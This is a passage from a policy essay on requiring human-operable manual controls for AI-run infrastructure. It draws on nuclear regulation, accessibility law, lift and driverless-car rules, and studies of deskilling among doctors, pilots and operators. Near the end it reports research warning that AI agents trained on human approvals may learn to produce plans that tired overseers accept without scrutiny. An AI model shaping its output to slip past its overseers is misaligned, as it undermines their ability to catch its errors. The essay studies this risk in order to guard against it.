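Readiness makes up two-thirds of the total, and most of that is the salaries of two extra operators. The initial $900,000 is a quarter of what the utility spends or gives up in the first ten years, whereas in the department's figures for the web rule, the initial work is more than half of the ten-year cost. Good design can therefore do less to make an operability duty affordable than it does for a website. Sharing the two operators equally with two neighbouring towns would save this utility $120,000 a year, much more than a cheaper panel could.

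Planning ahead still matters, because adding the controls to a finished plant could make an otherwise affordable duty too expensive. If adding them late cost three times as much, the total would rise to about $451,000 a year. At ten times as much, it would be about $871,000. These multiples are Level Access's ratios for websites and may not hold for pumps.

Whether the controls are worth $331,233 a year depends on how often the AI fails. In the earlier invented example, a failure without manual controls cost the utility $1 million and the town another $10 million. If the controls prevent that loss, they are worth having if failures would otherwise happen at least once every 33 years or so. A utility that considered only its own loss would want them only if it expected a failure at least every three years or so. A more reliable AI would weaken the case for the duty, but three years of operation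 is too short to confirm that a system fails only once in 33 years.

Size matters as much for utilities as it does for websites. For a utility with 20,000 customers, the cost is about $17 per customer per year. A utility with 1,200 customers could buy a smaller panel, but it would need almost as many operators. If its total cost were the same, it would be about $276 per customer per year.

### When the machine does the job better

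The loss of performance is small in this example because people run the plant only three days a year. If the law required a person to operate the pumps all the time, the utility would lose the whole $200,000 saving. Requiring human operation could also harm people's health. If an AI adjusts the chlorine in drinking water more accurately than an operator can, requiring the operator to do it would make the water less safe.

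Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks legislators routinely ignore such losses. In *Automation Rights*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review Online, Lobel (2024) observes that laws often require a human in the loop, especially when the stakes are high, but hardly ever require automation where it has proved safer. Lobel blames a double standard, in which people judge AI by its failures without comparing them with human failures. People also prefer what they already have and overestimate their own performance.

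Lobel proposes "automation rights", meaning a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. Lobel supports the California governor's 2023 and 2024 vetoes of bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, because a driver who overrides the system might make the road more dangerous.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price find that law already regularly affects whether humans stay in the loop or leave it, which complicates this picture. But they also support Lobel's concern by warning that policymakers fall into a trap when they try to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human. Lobel's evidence is uneven, since it includes progress in diagnosing breast cancer but also COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and whose fairness people have long disputed.

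The argument is strong against laws that make people do a job the machine does better, but much weaker against an operability duty, which requires only that people be able to take over. Lobel's own exception to the pattern is a rule that lets airliners fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if they use an autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough. The rule requires automation, but the pilots still have to train. A water law could likewise require both that an AI control the chlorine in normal operation and that the crew be able to do it if the AI fails.

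The remaining cost is the $50,000 a year that the utility loses by running a simpler network, even when nothing goes wrong. Lobel's comparison would be useful before a regulator requires the simpler design. The regulator should ask how much better the complex network performs, and whether an extra storage tank would give people enough time to manage that network.

### Who should pay

Many town leaders told the SBA Office of Advocacy that the web rule was an "unfunded mandate" because it requires spending but provides no money. At the office's 2023 meeting with local governments, participants said they would have to divert funds from services like transport, sanitation and policing. Some wanted federal grants. Water suppliers would recognize this problem, since some special districts have budgets as low as $3,000 a year.

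An unfunded duty may lead owners to cut a service instead of improving it. Officials told the office that towns were removing documents from their websites or closing the sites, which they called a "digital book burning". One town said it might have to stop taking card payments online. These reports come from opponents of the rule, and some of the documents may go unread, but closing a website doesn't help a town's disabled residents.

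A water utility could respond to the duty by not using AI. A plant run by people would need the panel, spare parts and six operators anyway, so without the duty the AI in the example would save $465,000 a year, before counting the price of the AI itself. With the duty, it would save about $134,000, so the utility would adopt an AI that cost $100,000 a year but not one that cost $200,000. That is reasonable if the more expensive AI only saves electricity, but bad if it would also make the water safer.

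In the example, the town receives $10 of every $11 that the controls save, so it is fair for residents to pay for most of them through water bills or taxes. Small utilities would need help from a larger group of taxpayers. The SBA Office of Advocacy suggests exempting governments with fewer than 10,000 people from the web rule. A similar exemption for water would leave out the towns least able to arrange another supply in an emergency, so grants would be better. AI suppliers could reasonably pay for the design, because they can spread the cost of a manual mode over all their customers, but they can't keep a town's operators practiced at using it.

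Where companies compete, applying the duty to all of them would remove part of the competitive disadvantage of keeping human controls. Suppose two parcel companies could each keep a dispatch room that people can run, for $1 million a year. If only one does, it has to charge more or earn less, and it may give up the room to keep up with its rival. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) describes this pressure. If the law requires both companies to keep a room, neither gains by closing its own.

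Companies bound by the same law might still not compete on equal terms. If compliance costs each company $1 million a year, one that carries 10 million parcels would pay 10 cents a parcel, and one that carries a million would pay $1. The larger company might even support the law for that reason. Legislators could reduce the difference by letting small companies share a dispatch room, provided the room could handle all of them at once. They would also have to cover foreign companies that serve the same customers, as the Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990 did by including imported sets.

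## Safety rules that already require manual controls

Safety rules offer another model for an operability duty. Some already require manual controls for automated systems, and regulators check those controls before the systems go into use. The most detailed example comes from American nuclear plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry have argued for decades about what operators must be able to do by hand when a plant's computers fail.

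### Why backup computers can fail together

A reactor's protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure, and shuts down the reactor or starts emergency cooling when they pass a limit. Designers install several copies of the equipment so the others can do the job if one breaks. This works well against worn-out parts, which rarely fail at the same moment, but not against a programming error, because every copy contains it.

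Suppose a system has four copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an emergency. If they fail independently, all four will fail in one emergency out of a trillion. But if they all run the same software, and one emergency in 100,000 triggers an error that makes it fail, then all four will fail about ten million times as often, and adding a fifth copy with the same software wouldn't help.

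This is a common-cause failure, as was the cable fire at Browns Ferry. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), then the NRC's senior staff official, dates the concern to the mid-1960s, before plants applied to use digital protection systems. Dorman explains that digital systems made it worse because they rely on software and can combine more functions than the older analogue equipment.

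All but the simplest digital systems have too many possible ways of failing for anyone to test them completely, according to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). An error can therefore stay hidden until an unusual event triggers it in every copy. The system may then fail to act, or act when nothing is wrong.

### The 1993 policy

The NRC's staff proposed a policy on common-cause failures in April 1993, and the commissioners who lead the agency approved a softer version that July. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* contains its four requirements:

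1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough protection against a common failure of its digital controls.
2. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant works out what would happen if the digital system failed too.
3. If that failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs another means of doing the same job or a different one that also protects it. The other means must be unlikely to fail for the same reason.
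4. The main control room must have displays and controls, independent of the digital safety system and different from it, that let operators monitor the plant and start critical safety functions by hand.

The manual controls work at "system level", so an operator can start a whole function with one switch instead of opening every valve separately. Dorman lists five critical functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, sealing off the containment building and keeping that building intact.

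The staff had wanted the controls to be "safety grade", meaning built to the standard of the main safety equipment, and hard-wired, with no software between the switch and the equipment. The commissioners dropped the first demand and turned the second into general guidance. They also let applicants analyse the failures with realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones, because they considered such failures too unlikely to be part of the normal basis for a plant's design.

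### The industry's case against it

By 2022 the industry wanted a new policy. Campbell (2022) argued for one in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents plant owners and suppliers. In the early 1990s the nuclear industry had little experience with digital controls and few standards for designing them or writing their software. Since then, carmakers, aircraft makers and chemical plants had come to rely on digital safety systems. Yet the NRC still told applicants to assume that the digital system would fail, and the only remedy it accepted was a backup of a different kind.

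Campbell argues that adding a second system can make plants less safe. The extra system costs money to buy, engineer and maintain, which discourages owners from replacing obsolete equipment. One utility reported that digital upgrades to its feedwater and turbine controls had cut the related emergency shutdowns by 74% to 95%. A second system also adds complexity, which aviation experts have linked to errors behind aircraft accidents, and it doesn't help if engineers build both systems from the same mistaken specification.

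The argument about cost is serious, because an operability duty could also deter utilities from adopting AI. The shutdown figures are less relevant. They show that digital controls work well from day to day, but they come from equipment outside the safety systems and are weak evidence about an error that might appear once in decades. The point about specifications is a strong objection to using a second computer as the backup but a weaker objection to using a person, because an operator who sees the core overheating can start the cooling even if nobody foresaw the situation, as long as her gauge is right and she has a switch.

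Campbell's letter also included a sample replacement policy with three requirements instead of four. The sample mentioned manual action as one measure an applicant might choose, but left out the separate requirement for controls in the control room.

### The 2023 revision

The NRC's staff agreed to much of this. Under their proposal, an applicant could use a risk assessment, which estimates how often different combinations of failures would damage the reactor. If a common-cause failure added little to the total, the plant might not need a second automatic system. Dorman warns that nobody has enough experience to say how often digital systems fail in this way. An applicant can instead assume that the failure happens and calculate how much it increases the risk. Under the 2024 guidance, the failure is not significant if it raises the annual chance of core damage by less than one in a million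 and that of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million.

But the staff refused to treat the controls in the control room this way. Without them, Dorman wrote, operators couldn't perform the critical safety functions manually if the digital system failed. An owner could still request an exemption, and the staff would inform the commissioners before deciding.

In May 2023 the commissioners approved their staff's proposal, with edits that made it more flexible (NRC, *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*). They kept the requirement for displays and controls "independent and diverse from" the digital system, but let an applicant propose "a different approach" if the plant's design has "a commensurate level of safety". Veil (2023) sent the new policy to the agency's reviewers that July in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause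 Failures* and reminded them that the controls still don't have to be hard-wired.

How much the new sentence weakens the policy depends on what reviewers accept. The 2024 guidance tells them to check several things about the manual controls:

- Operators have the time, procedures and training to carry out the necessary actions reliably, as in the NRC's criteria for fires.
- The control room has at least the displays and controls they need for every critical safety function.
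- The controls are unlikely to fail along with the digital system. For example, they can connect to the safety equipment at a point beyond anything the faulty software could affect.

Most of these checks also apply to an applicant who proposes a different approach, wherever the equipment is. The exception therefore seems to give designers more freedom over where to put controls than over whether to have them, although an applicant could try to justify leaving some out.

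A draft of the guidance stated that controls outside the main control room would not be enough. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that this contradicted the commissioners. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* records that the staff disagreed but changed the text anyway. The staff rejected the institute's request to limit the risk calculation to manual actions meant to make up for the failure. They insisted on counting every action the failure could affect, since a fault that silences an alarm can also disrupt work unrelated to the backup.

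The institute was the only organisation that commented on the draft. Guidance on an operability law could attract equally one-sided comments.

The check on timing needs reliable evidence. *Challenges for Human Reliability Analysis in New Nuclear Power Plant Designs* (Bye, Julius and Boring, 2022) describes a study in which some analysts only asked experienced operators and instructors about a time-critical emergency, while others walked through it with them step by step. Only the second group discovered that there wasn't enough time to finish the required actions. A regulator who accepted a utility's assurance that its crew could run the pumps by hand might make the same mistake as the first group.

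Even the benefit of having two different systems is hard to measure. Another NRC text accepts that identical systems are more likely to fail together, but its writers couldn't recall anyone quantifying the benefit of using different ones. The benefit of an operability duty would also be hard to measure, so legislators would probably have to adopt it without knowing exactly how many failures it would prevent.

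### Reactors that need few operators or none

Newer rules take a different approach to safety, in which the designer tries to make human action unnecessary. Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It creates a category for plants that can meet the safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an accident. These plants can use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead of individually licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes them as plants whose core safety functions don't depend on humans.

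Two days later, the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. To qualify, a reactor would have to contain no more than ten tonnes of nuclear fuel, measured as heavy metal, and keep off-site radiation doses to 1 rem or less in a broad range of accidents. The NRC bases eligibility on a reactor's ability to prevent or limit accidents without powered safety systems or help from an operator.

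Part 57 would also let companies operate reactors remotely or autonomously, and the NRC would adjust its staffing and qualification requirements to match. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), defines remote operation as controlling the reactor from outside the site boundary. Applicants would still have to submit a staffing plan, a training programme and an account of how the design suits the people who use it. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists remote and autonomous operation among the subjects on which the agency asked for comments by 15 June.

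Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors. This would save money on an ordinary day, but identical reactors can share a fault, and then they could all need the operator at once. The arrangement is safe only if the reactors can handle faults without an operator.

The NRC is also revising many of its other rules. In July 2026 it proposed a package of 17 measures that includes more alternatives to prescriptive requirements, according to Power Magazine. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC press release that its regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". Campbell made a similar complaint in 2022.

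Legislators could borrow this approach for parts of a waterworks. Even if nobody is watching the level, an overflow pipe protects a reservoir by carrying excess water safely away, but it can't keep the taps running.

### Official advice on AI in operational technology

The NRC can refuse a licence, but operators of most other infrastructure have only advice on how to keep people in control of AI. In the most relevant guidance, from December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which means preventing physical harm to people and equipment.

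Their advice on human decisions depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, the owner can review them using the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it rewrites the instructions that run the equipment, the owner should define when a person has to step in, for example when a reading passes a safety limit or differs from another sensor's.

The agencies also want owners to plan for the AI to fail. Owners should decide in advance how badly the AI can perform before the plant goes back to other methods, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. When buying equipment, they should negotiate the conditions under which an operator can turn off its AI features, and ask whether the equipment can work without a constant internet connection. Small utilities could include these terms in a common contract.

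The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may forget how to run the equipment without it, and may miss a danger that the AI has missed. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or their own senses. They also expect that staff who are involved in decisions will stay trained for emergencies. That seems optimistic if the involvement consists of approving pump schedules, because an operator could do this for years without operating a valve by hand.

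None of this is binding, and California's SB 833, which would have made human approval compulsory for some state agencies, has stalled.

Like the CISA guidance, the NRC's review guidance isn't binding, but an applicant who departs from it must identify the differences and explain why the alternative is acceptable. Legislators could apply the same rule to the CISA guidance with little difficulty. A utility could still ignore the advice on manual fallback, but it would have to tell its regulator why.

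### Lifts, driverless cars and a hacked power grid

Firefighters have had their own controls in lifts for decades. Under the American lift safety code, ASME A17.1, a smoke detector or a key switch sends the lift to a designated floor, where it stops answering calls from passengers. A firefighter can then take it over with a key inside the car. The doors then open only if the firefighter holds down a button, so they don't automatically expose the crew to a burning corridor on arrival. The code also calls for monthly tests of these functions, with written records.

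The rule gives control to a trained group and keeps everyone else out, as an operability duty would. It lets a firefighter override the lift's normal automatic behaviour, but she still depends on the lift's own motor and controller and has to take the stairs if either fails.

A driverless car that stops in front of a fire engine raises a similar issue. California requires companies that test cars without a driver to give the emergency services a plan explaining how to tell whether a car is driving itself, how to switch off the automation and how to get the car off the road. From July 2026, a 2024 law, AB 1777, also requires companies to keep a telephone line open for emergency crews and to fit each car with a device through which crews can speak to a remote operator. When emergency officials close off an area, the law gives a company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

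The telephone line and the two-minute order depend on the company's staff and a working mobile network, which a large fire or earthquake could disrupt. A crew that can disable a car and push it aside needs neither. But none of these duties requires that anyone at the scene be able to drive the car to its destination.

The strongest evidence that manual controls can restore a service comes from a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. On 23 December, hackers broke into three electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers by remote control, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also sabotaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours.

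AI played no part in the attack, and the case supports keeping manual controls more than it supports any particular law. The hackers had disabled the main controls and the means of remote recovery, but they couldn't remotely disable a handle at the substation. Manual recovery still required breakers that worked without the network and enough staff who knew which ones to close and could reach them.

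### Comparing the two models

The table compares accessibility law with the NRC's policy on digital safety systems.

| | Accessibility law | Nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New construction, an alteration, a purchase or the offer of a service | An application for a new plant, or for a digital system that needs the NRC's approval |
| Test | Whether the building or product meets technical or functional criteria | Whether operators could still perform critical safety functions if the digital system failed |
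| Enforcer | Users who sue, regulators and public buyers | NRC reviewers, before the system goes into use |
| Exemption | Mainly cost, difficulty or a fundamental change to the service | A different approach with a comparable level of safety, or an individual exemption |

The NRC treats plants that already have a licence as adequately protected against common-cause failures, but a new digital system may need new protection. The ADA has a similar trigger, since altering a building brings further duties.

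An operability duty needs the kind of test used in nuclear safety reviews, where the reviewer assumes that the main system has failed and asks what people could still do. An accessibility inspection is a weaker model for this because it checks whether people can use a website or a ramp in its normal condition.

The NRC's reviews don't depend on an injured person suing, but they need engineers, human-factors specialists and risk analysts to work on the same application. The United States has far more water systems than nuclear plants, so a water regulator would have to rely on simpler tests, such as drills.

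The nuclear exemption would suit an operability duty better than undue burden does. A utility that claims undue burden has to show that it can't afford the controls, which doesn't protect the town. Under the nuclear model, it would have to offer something that protects the town equally well. It might propose a storage tank holding three days' supply instead of a manual panel, and the regulator could accept this if staff could reliably repair or replace the AI within three days.

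Regulators would need a measure for comparing the options. The NRC can use the estimated chance of core damage, while a water regulator might use the expected number of hours that customers would go without safe water. Utilities would have an incentive to choose optimistic figures for the AI's reliability. The regulator could prevent this by assuming, as the NRC does, that the failure happens.

In one important way, the draft clause would require more of a small utility's crew than the NRC's policy requires of a reactor's operators. The crew would have to keep water running for 72 hours without AI. A reactor's manual controls let operators shut it down, cool it and contain its radioactivity, but not necessarily keep generating electricity. Other power stations can supply that electricity, but few towns have a second waterworks.

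## Whether people can still use the controls they are given

Using a pump panel, unlike using a ramp, requires knowing what the pumps should be doing. Accessibility law therefore offers little evidence for the argument's last premise, that people with working controls can use them to oversee the system. That evidence has to come from people who already work with automation, such as plant operators, doctors, pilots and ships' crews.

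### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why better automation can make a person's job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, but gets less practice at taking over as the automation becomes more reliable.

When operators have to bring a tank back to its proper level by hand, a practised one makes a few adjustments and the level settles, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so a practised operator who has spent years watching a screen may behave like the novice. She may also be unable to tell whether a fault or her own corrections are making the level swing. And she will probably be taking over because something has already gone wrong, when the job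 needs more skill than usual.

The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing what happens. They also need to know its present state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from an AI in the middle of the night has had no such preparation. The operator in the earlier reservoir example had 35 minutes to spare, and getting a feel for the process could use up most of that time.

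Monitoring is no easier, since vigilance experiments show that even a highly motivated person can't keep looking effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an AI might respond to a leaking water main by pumping harder, so the pressure would look normal until the pumps reached their limit.

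Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a computer makes better decisions than a person because it weighs more information and does so faster, the person can't check those decisions as the computer makes them. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

In 1983 former manual operators were still supervising many automated plants, and Bainbridge worried that the plants depended on skills the next generation would never acquire. The most successful systems might therefore need the most spending on training. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch concludes that engineers still haven't solved these problems. Strauch also cites an experiment in which people noticed failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they only monitored it.

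### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known recent evidence of skill fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. They were running a trial in which the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares how 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system and the three months after.

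Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived, but in only 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. That was also below the original 28.4%, though this second difference could be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see many more people from their waiting lists, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed. The doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń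 and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way. A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

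| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. Based on these figures, a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely among the experienced doctors, but a smaller one is possible. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

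Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may disappear once people get used to working without AI again. An operator whose AI fails one night is in the same position as the Polish doctors. She may also have had less practice than they did, because the doctors in both studies still handled the camera and searched the screen themselves, while an AI that runs the pumps leaves her little to do.

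### What pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and research on them shows that some skills last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation taken away. The pilots flew by hand in some tests and navigated without the flight computer in others. In the remaining tests, an instrument failed after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings.

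| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Follow the course by hand while arriving | 1 in 48 attempts |
| Hold the assigned altitude by hand while arriving | 5 in 48 attempts |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the correct heading after breaking it off | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Hold the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |

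The pilots could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble knowing where they were and what to do next. Only one completed the whole navigation test without a significant error. All 16 remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't check it against the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude.

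The study had 16 pilots and no measurements from earlier in their careers, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. The copilot also wasn't allowed to point out mistakes, which a real copilot would do. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots who hadn't flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but forgot procedures.

Attention seems to matter as well. Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that pilots who follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills better than those who don't.

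Tests do detect a decline in manual skills if they are strict enough. *Flying the Needles* (2016) measured how precisely 126 airline pilots could fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Pilots may not notice the decline. In a study described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the American certification standard on all five basic manoeuvres.

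A simple drill would also miss failures like the faulty altimeter. Switching off the AI tests whether a crew can manage without it, but not whether they can recognise that a working screen is wrong. O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for the NRC in *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, reviewing experiments, plant experience and failures of digital equipment. They produced guidance on checking whether a nuclear plant's displays and controls help staff detect and manage equipment that has partly failed. The NRC added this guidance to its design guidelines in 2020. A water regulator could likewise include false readings in some of its drills.

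### The USS John S. McCain

A crew can also get into trouble when the equipment is working. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the busy Singapore Strait. A sailor using a touch screen to move control of the engines' thrust to another station accidentally moved the steering too. The helmsman thought the ship had lost its steering, but according to the safety magazine ISHN, it was available at the other station the whole time. The ship swung to port and collided with a tanker within three minutes, killing ten sailors.

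The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, blames the collision mainly on the U.S. Navy's weak oversight, which led to poor training and procedures (*Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*). The written instructions on the bridge didn't explain how to transfer control between stations, according to the findings published by the boating magazine PassageMaker. The Navy acknowledged that nobody on the bridge, including the commanding officer, had been properly trained to use the console after a steering failure.

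The NTSB concluded that the touch screen had also made the crew's errors more likely. Riviera, a shipping news site, quotes its explanation that mechanical throttles give "immediate and tactile feedback", because operators can see and feel the lever's position. The steering was also in a backup manual mode, which lacked a safeguard against accidental transfers of control. A manual mode can therefore be more dangerous than the normal one if it lacks the normal mode's protections and the crew doesn't understand it.

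According to another official report, described in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, several sailors on watch had come from a ship with significantly different steering controls. Small waterworks that share a crew to save money could have the same problem, because an operator who knows one town's panel might make a serious mistake on another's. These towns should use the same layout or train every operator on each panel.

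No AI was involved, and the Navy's failures were unusually broad. But the ship would have passed an inspection that checked only for working controls and people on duty to use them.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

People may also trust a machine they have good reason to doubt. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes an experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Although they had already seen it malfunction, all of them followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe one. This is a very simple case of automation bias, and practising with fire exits would not necessarily have prevented it.

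Htin complains that laws such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act require someone to oversee the machine without ensuring that the person can do it. The overseer may take the blame when the machine fails. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show. Htin argues that the job itself encourages such inattention, because it involves watching a system for hours that mostly works.

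Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring oversight can do harm. If people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, the requirement protects no one and lets an agency defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the employee who reviews its decisions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote Green's conclusion that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies make a product sound better for the environment than it is.

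The law can even give organisations a reason to appoint a token overseer. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation may be able to avoid those rights by having an employee click "approve". The researchers also cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together, on average, did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance where the AI was better and improve it where the person was better. If that holds for pump schedules, asking staff to approve each one could make the water service worse as the AI improves.

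Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summarising it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than a person can read them and keeps asking for permission, until the person approves without looking closely. They add a danger that Bainbridge couldn't have foreseen. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train the next version on them, that version may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept, which would make the next overseer's job even harder.

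Their paper is a position paper, and its evidence for this feedback loop comes from related problems, such as models that learn to flatter users. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and needs someone to keep track of a plan in progress. This explains why adapting may be difficult, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt, and the Norwegian doctors seem to have coped well enough after their AI was gone.

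Green's criticism applies fully to a utility that employs someone to approve an AI's schedules, but it is weaker against a duty that the utility can fail. Wilson and colleagues themselves distinguish decision systems from control loops, in which sensors measure the effect of each action and the controller responds. A waterworks has such a loop, because the gauge soon shows an operator whether opening a valve helped. A person reviewing an algorithm's refusal of a benefit may never learn whether it was right.

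The duty could still make a bad AI seem acceptable. A utility might pass its yearly drill and then claim that its AI must be safe because people can take over. But the drill tests only whether the crew can cope without the AI, not whether the AI detects contamination or treats every neighbourhood fairly. Regulators should therefore judge the AI separately and not count a successful drill in its favour.

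### How much practice and design can help

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers have proposed many solutions, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

Regular practice has the best support. The results for long-haul pilots suggest that manual skills depend on recent use, although those pilots also differ from short-haul crews in other ways, such as their schedules. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. The 50 hours of practice a year in the earlier cost example would give each operator about an hour a week.

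Staff may avoid practising even when they are allowed to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* attributes the decline in manual flying partly to restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that monitoring systems will flag their mistakes. If a utility recorded every clumsy adjustment under the operator's name, its operators would have the same reason to leave the AI on. The utility would do better to use practice records only for training.

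Drills for rare faults are harder to design. In the 747 study, pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A crew that always practises the same power cut could pass every year and still not know what to do when a gauge gives a false reading. Inspectors could vary the fault without telling the crew in advance, but they can't simulate one that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching operators general strategies rather than set responses. According to Htin, American railway rules already require training on the limits of automatic train control, so a legal duty to train people for failure would not be new.

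Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether the overseer catches them. If an AI makes one dangerous mistake every ten years and an operator is on duty a quarter of the time, she would expect to encounter fewer than one in a 30-year career. If her employer planted an error every month, it would know within a year whether she notices them. But Bainbridge warns that if designers artificially make a computer fail more often, operators will stop trusting it. Telling the operator about each planted error afterwards might limit this loss of trust, since she would know which mistakes were real.

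Limits on workload are meant to reduce fatigue. Breaks and rotation between tasks make sense given the half-hour limit on vigilance, but Mitchell and colleagues propose them without testing them on people who oversee agents. Too little work can also be a problem. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit. An AI might therefore help most when a plant is busy, and a quiet night would be a good time for the crew to run the plant themselves. The experts in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted to contribute meaningfully to the work, which is another reason to give operators something to do.

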